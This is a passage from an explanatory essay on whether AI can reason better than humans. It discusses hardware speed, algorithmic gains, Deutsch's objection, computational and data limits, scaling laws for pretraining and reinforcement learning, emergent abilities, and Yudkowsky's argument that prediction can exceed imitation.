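| Editability | Experiments on living brains are difficult | Quality |
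| New modules | Evolution supplied special machinery for sight, but not for programming | Quality |

Processors are ten million times faster than neurons. The brain compensates by working in parallel, but Bostrom estimates that anything it does in under a second can take at most about a hundred sequential steps. Signal speed also limits size. If a signal must cross a system and return within 10 milliseconds, a brain can be up to about 60 centimetres across and an optical computer up to about 1,500 kilometres.

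More speed doesn't always mean proportionately faster results. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, cites Amdahl's law, which gives the gain from using n processors instead of one when a fraction f of the work can be divided among them:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / n)

If 90% of a task can be divided among processors, 1,000 of them finish it only about 9.9 times faster than one, because the remaining 10% still has to be done in order. The extra processors may be more useful for considering more possibilities in the same time. Sotala suggests that this could work like a larger working memory, and notes that brain size correlates with intelligence among rats, among humans and across species. Extra processors may therefore improve the quality of reasoning as well as its speed.

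A larger working memory could let a machine reason in better ways, not only faster. Suppose a decision depends on eight factors, and any two of them might interact. That makes 28 pairs, but someone who can keep four factors in mind sees only six pairs at a time. Writing down all eight keeps the person from forgetting them, but they still have to think of comparing the two that matter. A mind that held all eight at once could notice the interaction directly.

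Editing an AI system could improve its reasoning because developers can change a copy, test it and keep the change only if it helps. Sotala imagines doing this with thousands or millions of copies. In a modest example, Huang and colleagues corrected biases inside two models, but this harmed one model's other abilities, which shows why testing matters.

New modules are more speculative. The human visual system corrects for lighting, so people see a blue object as blue in both yellow and red light. Sotala describes AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for a similar module that would recognise when two differently written programs do the same thing. A human programmer usually has to work that out line by line.

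Sotala also lists handicaps that a machine might not share with people:

- People often replace a hard question with an easier one. Asked how much a company will grow in five years, they may answer how fast it has grown so far.
- People tend to imagine other minds as human, even after instructions not to.
- People may have evolved to believe what is useful among other people, such as that they will succeed, whether or not it is true.

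Removing any of these biases would make conclusions more accurate without making reasoning faster. Language models turned out to have several of them, along with others that people don't have, although in 2012 it was reasonable to suppose that an AI might never have the human ones. Whether AI has an advantage here therefore depends on how easily developers can find and remove its biases.

Another AI researcher, Bach, objected in 2010 that companies, governments and universities are already more powerful than any individual, and that AI would give them more power but not a new kind of power. Sotala replies that an organisation can add people but cannot speed up a single line of thought or redesign its members' minds. Organisations also lose efficiency as they grow, and small groups within them can divert them from their original goals.

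### One problem, more speed and a better method

The difference between a faster machine and a better method is easiest to see in a search problem. Someone with a gift card wants to know whether any set of items in a shop adds up to exactly the card's value. The obvious method is to try every set. Each item is either in or out, so n items make 2ⁿ sets. A computer that checks a billion sets a second needs about 18 minutes for 40 items.

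A computer a million times faster could handle 60 items in the same 18 minutes, only 20 more than before, because 2²⁰ is about a million. Another million-fold increase would add another 20.

A better method keeps a list of the totals that are possible so far. Suppose three items cost £3, £5 and £8. The list starts with 0. After the first item it contains 0 and 3, and after the second it contains 0, 3, 5 and 8. The third item adds 11, 13 and 16. There are eight possible sets of items but only seven totals, because the £8 item costs the same as the other two together, and £8 appears on the list only once.

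This saving is small with three items but grows quickly as more are added. With 1,000 items priced in whole pounds and a £500 card, the list never has more than 501 useful entries, so the computer needs about half a million steps, which the original, slower computer finishes in under a thousandth of a second. Trying every set would mean checking about 10³⁰¹ of them, which no increase in speed could make possible.

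Better methods have had large effects in practice too. Sotala cites a production-planning benchmark on which computers improved 43-million-fold between 1988 and 2003, with hardware contributing a factor of about 1,000 and algorithms about 43,000. AI systems now find such methods themselves. The Random Archivist's *The Machines Have Done Their Homework* lists Smale's ninth problem among the results that OpenAI released on 24 November 2026. Linear programming is the mathematics behind much production planning, and the problem is to find an efficient method for it whose number of steps doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have.

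For someone comparing reasoners, a better algorithm counts as a gain in quality, because a person who tries every set would not finish by any realistic deadline. One could still call it a gain in speed, since both computers would eventually give the same answer. Chalmers suggests separating gains in speed from gains in algorithms and stipulating which of them counts as intelligence.

### Deutsch's objection

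The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, thinks no machine could be fundamentally more intelligent than people, in the sense of being able to do a wider range of things in principle. He gives arguments about both hardware and software in *David Deutsch*, an interview with Patel for the Dwarkesh Podcast.

On hardware, Deutsch starts from the fact that brains are universal computers, able to run any program given enough time and memory. Hardware can therefore differ only in speed and memory capacity, and people can add both. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to think as fast. Deutsch applies this even to special machinery in the brain for love or mathematical insight. Any such machinery works by sending signals and changing the concentrations of chemicals, and an artificial device could do the same for someone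 born without it.

Deutsch holds that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that other beings may grasp ideas as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond an ape. Deutsch accepts that some things are impossible, but wants a specific explanation of why. In an essay published by the Oxford Martin School (2012), he says that people create explanations by conjecture and criticism, and that any artificial general intelligence would do the same and therefore be a person.

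The most direct reply is that no real brain is fully universal, because a universal computer needs unlimited memory. If an idea has more connected parts than a person can keep in mind, that person may be able to check each part and still never grasp the whole. Deutsch would answer that paper and computers supply the missing memory. But a person can carry out steps without understanding them. In a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, someone follows written rules for producing Chinese sentences without understanding any Chinese. Extra memory might give real understanding if it were joined closely enough to the brain, but a person without it still would not understand the idea.

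Universality also allows very large differences in efficiency. When the computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord argued that AI could not surpass the limits of its class of computation, Chalmers answered that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein all belong to the same class. A class that includes both mice and Einstein may include much better reasoners too. Similarly, the two methods for the gift card problem differ in efficiency even though both run on the same universal computer.

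Patel asked Deutsch whether adults with very low literacy could develop quantum computing if everyone is a universal explainer. Between 21% and 24% of American adults scored at the lowest level in a national literacy survey, which includes people who cannot find the expiry date on a driving licence. Deutsch said such adults could, apart from those with serious brain defects. He attributes the difference to software, meaning the knowledge, culture and interests a person has acquired. Patel replied that identical twins raised in different families have very similar IQ scores, with a correlation of about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that some unmeasured trait might affect how parents treat such children. That is possible, but the trait would need to have similar effects in many different families, and a partly inherited difference in ability is a simpler explanation.

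Even if Deutsch's claim about what people could understand in principle is true, a machine could still reach sounder conclusions than an unaided person on every question either of them ever faces. He agrees that people could not solve many versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, within the age of the universe. He also counts a person with a brain implant or a very fast computer as the same kind of thinker as one without.

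Recent results in mathematics partly support both sides. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. *The Month AI Conquered Math* (Alberto, 2026) reports that notable mathematicians saw original ideas in the result. In November Anthropic's Claude proved Valiant's 1979 conjecture about the limits of computation. The computer scientist Amnon Shashua told Globes, in *Approaching super-intelligence*, that no human mathematician would have thought of using the tools Claude chose.

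If Shashua is right, Claude did more than run through familiar methods quickly. But he leads an AI company that works on similar problems, and nobody can know what mathematicians would have tried in another fifty years. Claude also wrote a 70-page article that Globes calls persuasive. If people can follow a proof that a machine found, that fits Deutsch's view that people can understand what another mind discovers, though it also shows that understanding a solution is different from being able to find one.

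Deutsch has set a higher test. In September 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked him whether a future model would count as generally intelligent if it solved quantum gravity and could explain how. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* quotes his reply: "I think it would, yes." The explanation would have to cover why the model picked that problem, because Deutsch thinks human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. This fits poorly with his view in Digital Trends' *The father of quantum computing believes AGI will be a person* that the sign of general intelligence would be a theory of what it is, not something found in the machine.

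No model has passed the test yet. On 25 November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran presented an 83-page mathematical approach to quantising gravity that he developed with GPT-6 Astra. Inc. Russia reports that physicists are still debating the approach and that it is not a complete theory of quantum gravity.

### A different kind of mind

In *Satori Before Singularity*, Shanahan (2012) asks what a better cognitive architecture, or way of organising a mind, would be like. He redefines AI+ as AI that we cannot get simply by making human-level AI faster, larger or more numerous. This definition excludes most of Bostrom's list, perhaps even a bigger working memory, and leaves changes to how the mind works.

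Shanahan's own example is the self. He thinks people have a built-in habit of dividing an inner subject from the outside world, because evolution favoured creatures that cared about their own survival. Philosophers who reflect on this division get stuck on what consciousness is, or on whether a person would survive being copied into a computer. Shanahan calls a mind that has got past such questions "post-reflective" and finds hints of it in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work and in Buddhism.

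He thinks an AI could reach this state more easily than a person. Adapting an idea from the philosopher John Campbell, he imagines creatures that regularly split and merge, passing on their memories each time. Between these events, they stay stable long enough to follow a connected line of thought. René Descartes found that he could not doubt "I think, therefore I am", but these creatures would have little use for the "I" and might say only that there is thought. Software can copy and join memories, so a society like this is easier to imagine on computers than in biology.

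Shanahan's definition is more useful than his example. There is no obvious way to test whether a post-reflective mind is right or has just lost interest in the question. Chalmers notes that these superior minds share Shanahan's philosophical sympathies, and jokes that by the same reasoning they will certainly be dualists like Chalmers. Shanahan also accepts that an AI with only human-level intelligence could become post-reflective, so the change need not improve its conclusions on other subjects.

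Shanahan also suggests, more practically, that advanced thinking requires a huge number of parallel processes that compete and cooperate and can all work on one problem. An ordinary computer can imitate parallel processes by switching rapidly between them. If he is right, how well a machine thinks depends on how its processes are organised as well as on how many operations it performs per second.

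### Limits on every reasoner

Some questions have no general method of solution, however intelligent the reasoner is. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose such a program, H, existed. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program stops when given its own text as input. D runs forever if H predicts that the program stops, and stops if H predicts that it runs forever. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts. H is wrong about D, so H cannot exist.

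Such undecidable problems leave plenty of room for better reasoning, because a reasoner can still settle many individual cases. Deutsch makes a similar point about physics. If a law of nature contained a function that nobody could compute, physicists could still write it into their equations and study its properties, although they could not make every prediction.

Other problems are solvable in principle but take too many steps. The gift card method works because the prices are small whole numbers. If each price had hundreds of digits, the list of totals could become too long to compute, and computer scientists believe that no method solves every such case efficiently. Claude proved Valiant's conjecture, which concerns a related limit on computing the permanent of a square table of numbers. The permanent is the sum of all the products made by multiplying one number from each row, with no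 two from the same column. The determinant uses the same products but subtracts half of them, which makes a shortcut possible. A table with 20 rows has about 2.4 quintillion products, but the shortcut for the determinant takes only several thousand steps. Claude's proof means that no method using only addition and multiplication gives a comparable shortcut for the permanent of large tables.

Intractability restricts better reasoning less than it might seem to, because these limits usually concern exact answers to the hardest cases. A delivery company, for example, doesn't need the shortest possible route, and a good reasoner may find one within 1% of it.

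Chaotic systems, such as the weather, limit prediction in another way, because small measurement errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every two days, measuring the starting conditions a million times more accurately extends a useful forecast by only 20 doublings, or 40 days. The gain is smaller in the real atmosphere, where errors at small scales grow faster. A better reasoner could build a better weather model and give well-calibrated probabilities, but it could not calculate the details of a storm far in the future from measurements too imprecise to determine them.

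Missing data is probably the most common limit. If a piece of evidence is equally likely under two hypotheses, Bayes' rule leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, no matter who does the calculation. The astronomer Johannes Kepler once believed that the spacing of the planets followed from fitting the five regular solids, such as the cube, between their orbits. The theory was elegant and roughly matched the known distances, and it took more accurate observations to show that it was wrong. The mathematician Terence Tao tells this story to Patel in *Terence Tao*.

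A good reasoner can learn more from each observation by choosing which one to make next. But Inc. Russia points out that AI cannot shorten many of the real experiments that physics, chemistry and biology depend on. If a drug trial has to follow patients for five years, the result will take five years even if an AI designs the trial perfectly.

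## What more compute buys, and whether the gain is only quantitative

Developers can do little about missing data or slow experiments, but they can buy more computing power and use it for pretraining, reinforcement learning or longer answers. The gains are regular enough that developers can roughly estimate how much a given amount of compute will improve a model. It is harder to tell whether the extra compute makes the model's conclusions sounder or only strengthens abilities it already had.

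### The scaling law for pretraining

Researchers measure progress in pretraining by the loss, an average penalty for poor predictions. If a model gives the token that actually comes next a probability of p, the penalty is −ln p. A certain and correct prediction costs nothing, and a probability of 50% costs 0.69. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted a formula to the results:

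L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

- L is the loss on text that the model has not seen.
- N is the number of weights, and D is the number of tokens in the training text.
- E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text. It is above zero because nobody can predict every word. "She ordered a" can continue in many ways.
- A / N^α is the extra loss from a model of limited size, and B / D^β is the extra loss from limited text.
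- A and B set the scale of these two terms, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly they shrink as the model and the text grow.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so making both the model and the text ten times larger would take a hundred times the compute. The loss would be 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81, which is only 6% lower, but the part above 1.69, the floor that no amount of training removes, would halve. The floor is uncertain. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, refitted the formula in 2024 and estimated the floor, E, at 1.82.

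The formula also helps developers divide a compute budget between model size and training text. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published an earlier scaling law in 2020 and recommended increasing model size faster than the amount of text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow at the same pace, as *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) recounts. Chinchilla then outperformed a DeepMind model four times its size that was trained with about the same compute.

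In Kaplan's version, the loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. The philosopher Toby Ord calculates in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that halving the loss therefore takes 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times as much. Hoffmann's formula limits progress further, because the loss can never fall below E.

### Pretraining loss in recent models

In November 2026 OpenAI released *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, which gives the loss of the company's base models on a fixed sample of its own code. The table converts each loss into the typical probability that the model gave to the correct next token, assuming, as is usual, that the loss uses natural logarithms.

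| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability OpenAI connects with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive use of a chain of thought |
| A 2026 model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year since February, roughly seven times faster. OpenAI attributes most of the speedup to long-term investments in research and compute, and a smaller part to AI automating some of the work. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomes the figures as rare evidence from inside a closed company.

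*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, though they came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, so most of the gain must have come from later training and longer reasoning.

The curve calls for caution because the sample is small and contains only code, and because OpenAI changed how its software splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Ord suspects that the sudden bend is a measurement artefact. However, Microsoft reported a loss of 0.819 for its own MAI-2 Base on the same sample, close to that of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. This is some evidence that low losses don't come from a quirk of OpenAI's training data.

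### Returns to longer answers and more reinforcement learning

Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, compares the other two uses of compute. His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published in 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model. They show scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students. Over the range in the charts, the score rises roughly in line with the logarithm of compute:

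score ≈ a + b × log₁₀(compute)

A hundred times more inference compute raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, or about 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase. A hundred times more reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%, which is about half as much for each tenfold increase. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times more compute.

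Ord checked this against later models. In another OpenAI chart, which covers o1 and its successor o3, a 10,000-fold increase in training raised scores from about 26% to 88%. o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and needed about a third as many tokens for the same score. GPT-5 needed about a third as many as o3, which would fit another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, though OpenAI has not published that figure.

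Scaling up reinforcement learning was still worthwhile at first, because developers started with so little that large increases barely raised total training compute. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, multiplying it by ten raises the total by about 9%, from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute. Once it uses as much as pretraining, the same step raises the total from 2 to 11 times the pretraining compute. A chart from Elon Musk's company xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached this point in July 2025. Ord concluded that perhaps one or two more big increases were feasible.

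The 1% figure is only an illustration, and the true share varied widely. Epoch AI estimated that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model comparable to o1, cost about 20% as much as pretraining. For one of Nvidia's reasoning models, the share was under 1%.

Ord's data cover only models released between 2024 and August 2025. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that he estimated the slopes from a handful of points, and that better training methods can change those slopes. In one experiment, at a much smaller scale than o1, an improved reinforcement learning method gained more than twice as much from each tenfold increase in compute as a standard method did.

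That experiment probably tells us more than the o1 charts about where the returns end. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line:

R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^k)

R is the score after training with compute C, R₀ is the starting score, and R_max is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and k determines how steep the curve is. Some changes to the training method raised the ceiling, while many others only brought the model to the same ceiling sooner. *CoScale-RL* (2026) cites their finding that the early part of a run predicts the final accuracy.

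*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows mathematically that an S-shaped curve and a straight line can both closely match the same training run over a limited range of compute. So straight lines like those in the o1 charts can't show how close the ceiling is, and Ord presumes that they are the middle of an S. The ceiling may also move. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) models how the amount of pretraining changes the learning curve in post-training, so the better base models of 2026 may also have improved the returns to reinforcement learning.

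Ord's more important claim is that inference compute gives a model more time without making it more intelligent. He compares Anthropic's Claude before and after training as a reasoning model. When their answers were the same length, the reasoning model was only slightly better. Most of its gain came from chains of thought about 30 times longer.

It is fair to attribute the higher scores to extra time, but the ability to use that time well is part of good reasoning. A longer chain of thought is mere extra time only if the model could have used it equally well before. An untrained adult with a week to spare would still fail most AIME problems, and the base model could not make productive use of much longer chains until training gave it that ability.

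Later data also count against the idea that developers simply spent more on thinking. METR, the research group where Cotra and Denain work, measures the software tasks that models can complete by how long they take a human programmer. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates: 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. The last figure is very uncertain, with a range from 5 to 66 hours. When Redwood Research looked only at runs below various cost limits, the task length still doubled about every three months, even under the strictest limit. Models may succeed more often on tasks that happen to be cheap, which would make this result look stronger than it is.

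### Why scale might give only more of the same

In *The Scaling Paradox*, Ord compares the growth in compute to brute force. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 used about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Similarly, when a shopper tries every possible set of items, each small step forward multiplies the work. In most of computer science, a method that requires so much extra work for each step is a poor one.

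However, this argument is mainly about cost. Spending a hundred times more may produce a minor improvement or an entirely new ability, and we can't tell which from the loss. Ord accepts that a model's practical value may rise much faster than its loss falls.

More training data can raise a model's test score without adding general ability, so Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience into new skills. By this definition, a model that does better after a thousand times more practice may be no more intelligent than before.

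Chollet is right that a benchmark score can't distinguish skill from general ability. His argument is weaker against results on problems that nobody had solved, such as the distance conjecture that an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026, because no training text contained the answer. Such results show general ability within mathematics, but not that it carries over to other subjects, where the models may have had less practice. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of employees, according to its *Our latest work*. That standard is above the level of a typical adult, but the result suggests that success on the hardest mathematics doesn't guarantee success at ordinary professional work.

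In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that scaling laws are only observed regularities, like the steady shrinking of computer chips, and may stop holding. OpenAI's nearly flat losses between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 gave this some support, but the sharp fall in 2026 counts against a wall. Marcus also argued that predicting words well is not the same as understanding them, so the loss could keep falling while comprehension and reasoning stayed poor.

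The second argument has held up better, but only partly. Reasoning has improved as loss has fallen, but the connection is loose. OpenAI itself notes that a chain of thought greatly improves what a model can do without lowering its loss.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI whose early work helped start the race for scale, now also has doubts about scaling. He told Patel in November 2025 that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an "age of research", this time with big computers. He expected a hundred times more compute to make a difference but not to transform everything, mainly because models generalise much worse than people do. His position is the most moderate of these, since he treats compute as necessary but not sufficient.

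Many researchers agreed at the time. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for a report published in March 2025, and 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. About two thirds of the respondents worked in universities, and all had chosen to take part, so the figure may not represent the whole field. They answered before the mathematical results of 2026, and the question was about AGI, which is a higher bar than reasoning better than a typical person on most questions.

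### The bitter lesson

The best-known reply to such doubts is *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Looking back over 70 years of AI, he found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own knowledge of the subject into their programs, which was satisfying and helped at first. Then progress stalled, and a general method that could use far more compute overtook their approach. The chess program that beat the world champion in 1997, for example, relied on massive search, which disappointed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game.

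Language models appear to be another example. As Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes, developers made them better by making them bigger, and there is little hard evidence that this is about to stop working. In The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*, Altman argues that critics were too sure of what scaling could not do. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but he also concedes that language models seem much worse than people at very long tasks that require a lot of judgement.

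Sutton's history is a reason to prefer methods that keep improving as compute grows, but it doesn't show that compute is enough or identify those methods in advance. Search and learning were both general methods, and people still had to invent good versions of them. Sutton told Patel in 2025 that he doubted language models were the right method, because they depend on human text and don't learn from their own experience. So one can accept the bitter lesson and still agree with Sutskever.

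### How errors add up over a long task

Yann LeCun, who was chief AI scientist at Meta until he left in 2025, has offered a mathematical reason why scaling language models cannot lead to human-level AI. A model can't take back a token once it has written it. Suppose that each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, and that an answer never recovers. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

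P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

LeCun argues that the chance of a correct answer shrinks exponentially with its length. If each token independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, an answer of 100 tokens is correct about 37% of the time and one of 1,000 tokens almost never. On his account, more training may reduce the error rate, but long outputs will still become nonsensical.

The formula is correct, but both assumptions are doubtful. Most tokens are not critical, since a sentence can be worded in many ways without changing its meaning. And although a model can't delete a token, it can write that the last step was wrong and redo it. If it corrects a share r of its errors, the rate of uncorrected errors falls from e to e × (1 − r). Correcting nine errors out of ten reduces a rate of 1% to 0.1%.

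That reduction matters a great deal on long tasks. The table applies the same formula to whole steps instead of tokens.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing 1,000 steps | Length of task completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

The first two rows differ by less than one percentage point on a single step, which would look like a very small gain for the extra compute, but over a task of 1,000 steps that difference raises the success rate from almost zero to more than a third. So LeCun's formula can also support the case for scaling, because small gains in reliability make new tasks possible. Every tenfold cut in the error rate makes the achievable task ten times longer.

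Akshit Sinha and colleagues tested the effect of model size in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They gave models the plan and all the necessary facts, so that the models only had to carry out a long series of simple steps, keeping a running total. Larger models completed far more steps, even where smaller ones were nearly perfect at a single step. But models made more mistakes when the earlier text already contained some. Greater size did not fix this, while training models to reason before answering largely did.

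In 2025, Ord found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time fits METR's data quite well. Each model then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a half-life of 12 hours should complete tasks of about 4 hours 80% of the time, but only tasks of about 10 minutes 99% of the time. People's success rate fell less steeply on long tasks, perhaps because they are better at noticing and repairing their mistakes. The data were limited, and the models in them are now old.

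### Whether new abilities appear suddenly

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported that language models gain some abilities abruptly as they scale. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the curve for small models. GPT-3, for instance, scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems at smaller sizes, then improved sharply at about 13 billion weights. If scaling only gave more of the same, one would expect smooth improvement on such tasks too.

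Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jump often comes from how researchers score the test. Suppose an answer has five digits and counts only if all five are right. If the model gets each digit right with probability p, its score is p⁵. As p rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the score rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. A score that gave credit for each correct digit would show no jump. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on one large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. They also produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks by choosing such a rule.

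This explanation of many jumps is convincing, and it implies that better measurements could have predicted some of them. The jumps still matter for tasks like calculating a bank balance or writing a proof, where one wrong digit or false step makes the whole answer wrong. The strict score is the right measure for such tasks, and a smooth underlying improvement can still take a model from useless to useful within a short time.

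The scoring rule doesn't explain everything. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by their loss instead of their size. On some tests, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a certain value and then improved, even under scoring rules that give partial credit.

OpenAI similarly reports that conversation, useful chains of thought and new mathematics appeared in its own models at successively lower losses. It expects further abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, but Pachocki says he doesn't know what they will be. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* doubts that the lower loss caused the leap in mathematics, because nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time. That objection is hard to answer by comparing one company's successive models. Researchers would have to give base models with different losses the same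 later training and compare the results.

### More compute or better use of it

So far "more compute" has meant more operations, but the same number of operations can also achieve more. The cost of reaching a fixed score gives an idea of how fast this is happening. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, Epoch AI, September 2026) identified the cheapest model that could reach various scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. It estimated that the cost fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a version of o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do so for 0.04 cents a question.

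The rate varies widely around this average. The cost fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics and 7- to 10-fold on games. The cost of reaching a given level of performance fell about 75-fold a year when that level was new, but under 5-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects earlier estimates that vary even more, from about 3-fold a year on one set of competition problems to 1,000-fold on some other measures. These figures partly reflect how companies set prices, since a company can charge extra for an ability that nobody else offers and lower its price when competitors catch up. Developers may also train small models specifically for the tests, which would lower the cost of a given score without lowering the cost of equally good reasoning.

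Meanwhile, the best models cost more than ever. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The first system to reach a new level of reasoning needs a larger budget than the last one did, even though that level soon becomes cheap.

Researchers often combine the two effects in a single quantity:

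effective compute = operations performed × efficiency

*The Scaling Paradox* uses estimates from Epoch AI to put growth in training operations at about 4-fold a year and growth in algorithmic efficiency at about 3-fold, which multiply to about 12-fold. In this calculation, doubling efficiency has the same effect as doubling the number of operations, but it is difficult to tell how much of any real improvement came from each.

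The effects of more compute and better algorithms are hard to separate. A method may save no compute in a small model and a great deal in a large one, so no single number describes its efficiency. Developers also find better algorithms by running experiments, and those with more compute can run more of them, so spending on compute also improves efficiency. Because compute and efficiency have risen together for years, past models give a statistical analysis little basis for telling their effects apart.

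Training data make the division harder still. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of training recipe and public dataset from 2019 to 2025, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data helped as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, and better models and training methods helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase. Their largest runs used about two million times less compute than GPT-4, so the proportions may differ in leading models. The result also fits Chollet's suspicion, since better-chosen text might teach a model more of what the benchmarks test without improving its reasoning elsewhere.

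The most important distinction for the question of quality is between methods that save a fixed proportion of the compute and methods that change how quickly the compute needed grows. In Kaplan's scaling law, it grows with the 20th power of accuracy, where accuracy means one divided by the loss. A method that is three times as efficient cuts the compute to a third, but halving the loss again still takes about a million times as much. If a method reduced the power from 20 to 10, halving the loss would take about a thousand times as much. Similarly, a better method solved the gift card problem when no increase in speed could. Ord thinks that methods that reduce the power probably exist, because people acquire general intelligence without reading the entire internet.

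## How a model trained on human text can out-reason its authors

Most of what a base model learns comes from text that people wrote, which suggests a limit that extra compute could not remove. If training only teaches a model to imitate people, the model should at best reason as well as they do. AI researchers Richard Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, and David Silver hold a moderate version of this view. They accept that imitation can make a system competent at many tasks but doubt that it can make one superhuman. *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* (Crouse, 2025) quotes their claim that models have nearly used up what human data can teach them about mathematics, coding and science.

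### Predicting a text and writing it

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that pretraining requires a model to predict what people write, which can be much harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. Whoever wrote "8,633 = 89 × 97" only had to multiply. To predict what follows "8,633 =", a model has to find the factors, which is enormously harder than multiplying when the numbers have several hundred digits.

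The same is true of much ordinary text. Scientists run an experiment and write down what happened, but a model that predicts the results from the method has to work out what would happen. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives the example of doctors keeping case notes on a new disease they don't understand. To predict which symptom comes next, a model would need something like a theory of the disease. If Anyone Builds It's *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* gives the example of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who recorded the positions of the planets for years without discovering the laws behind them. Kepler later found those laws in Brahe's figures.

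Yudkowsky applies the argument to mistakes as well. Someone can predict that a pupil will wrongly say the ball costs 10 cents without believing it themselves. An actress can play an error-prone character without being equally error-prone.

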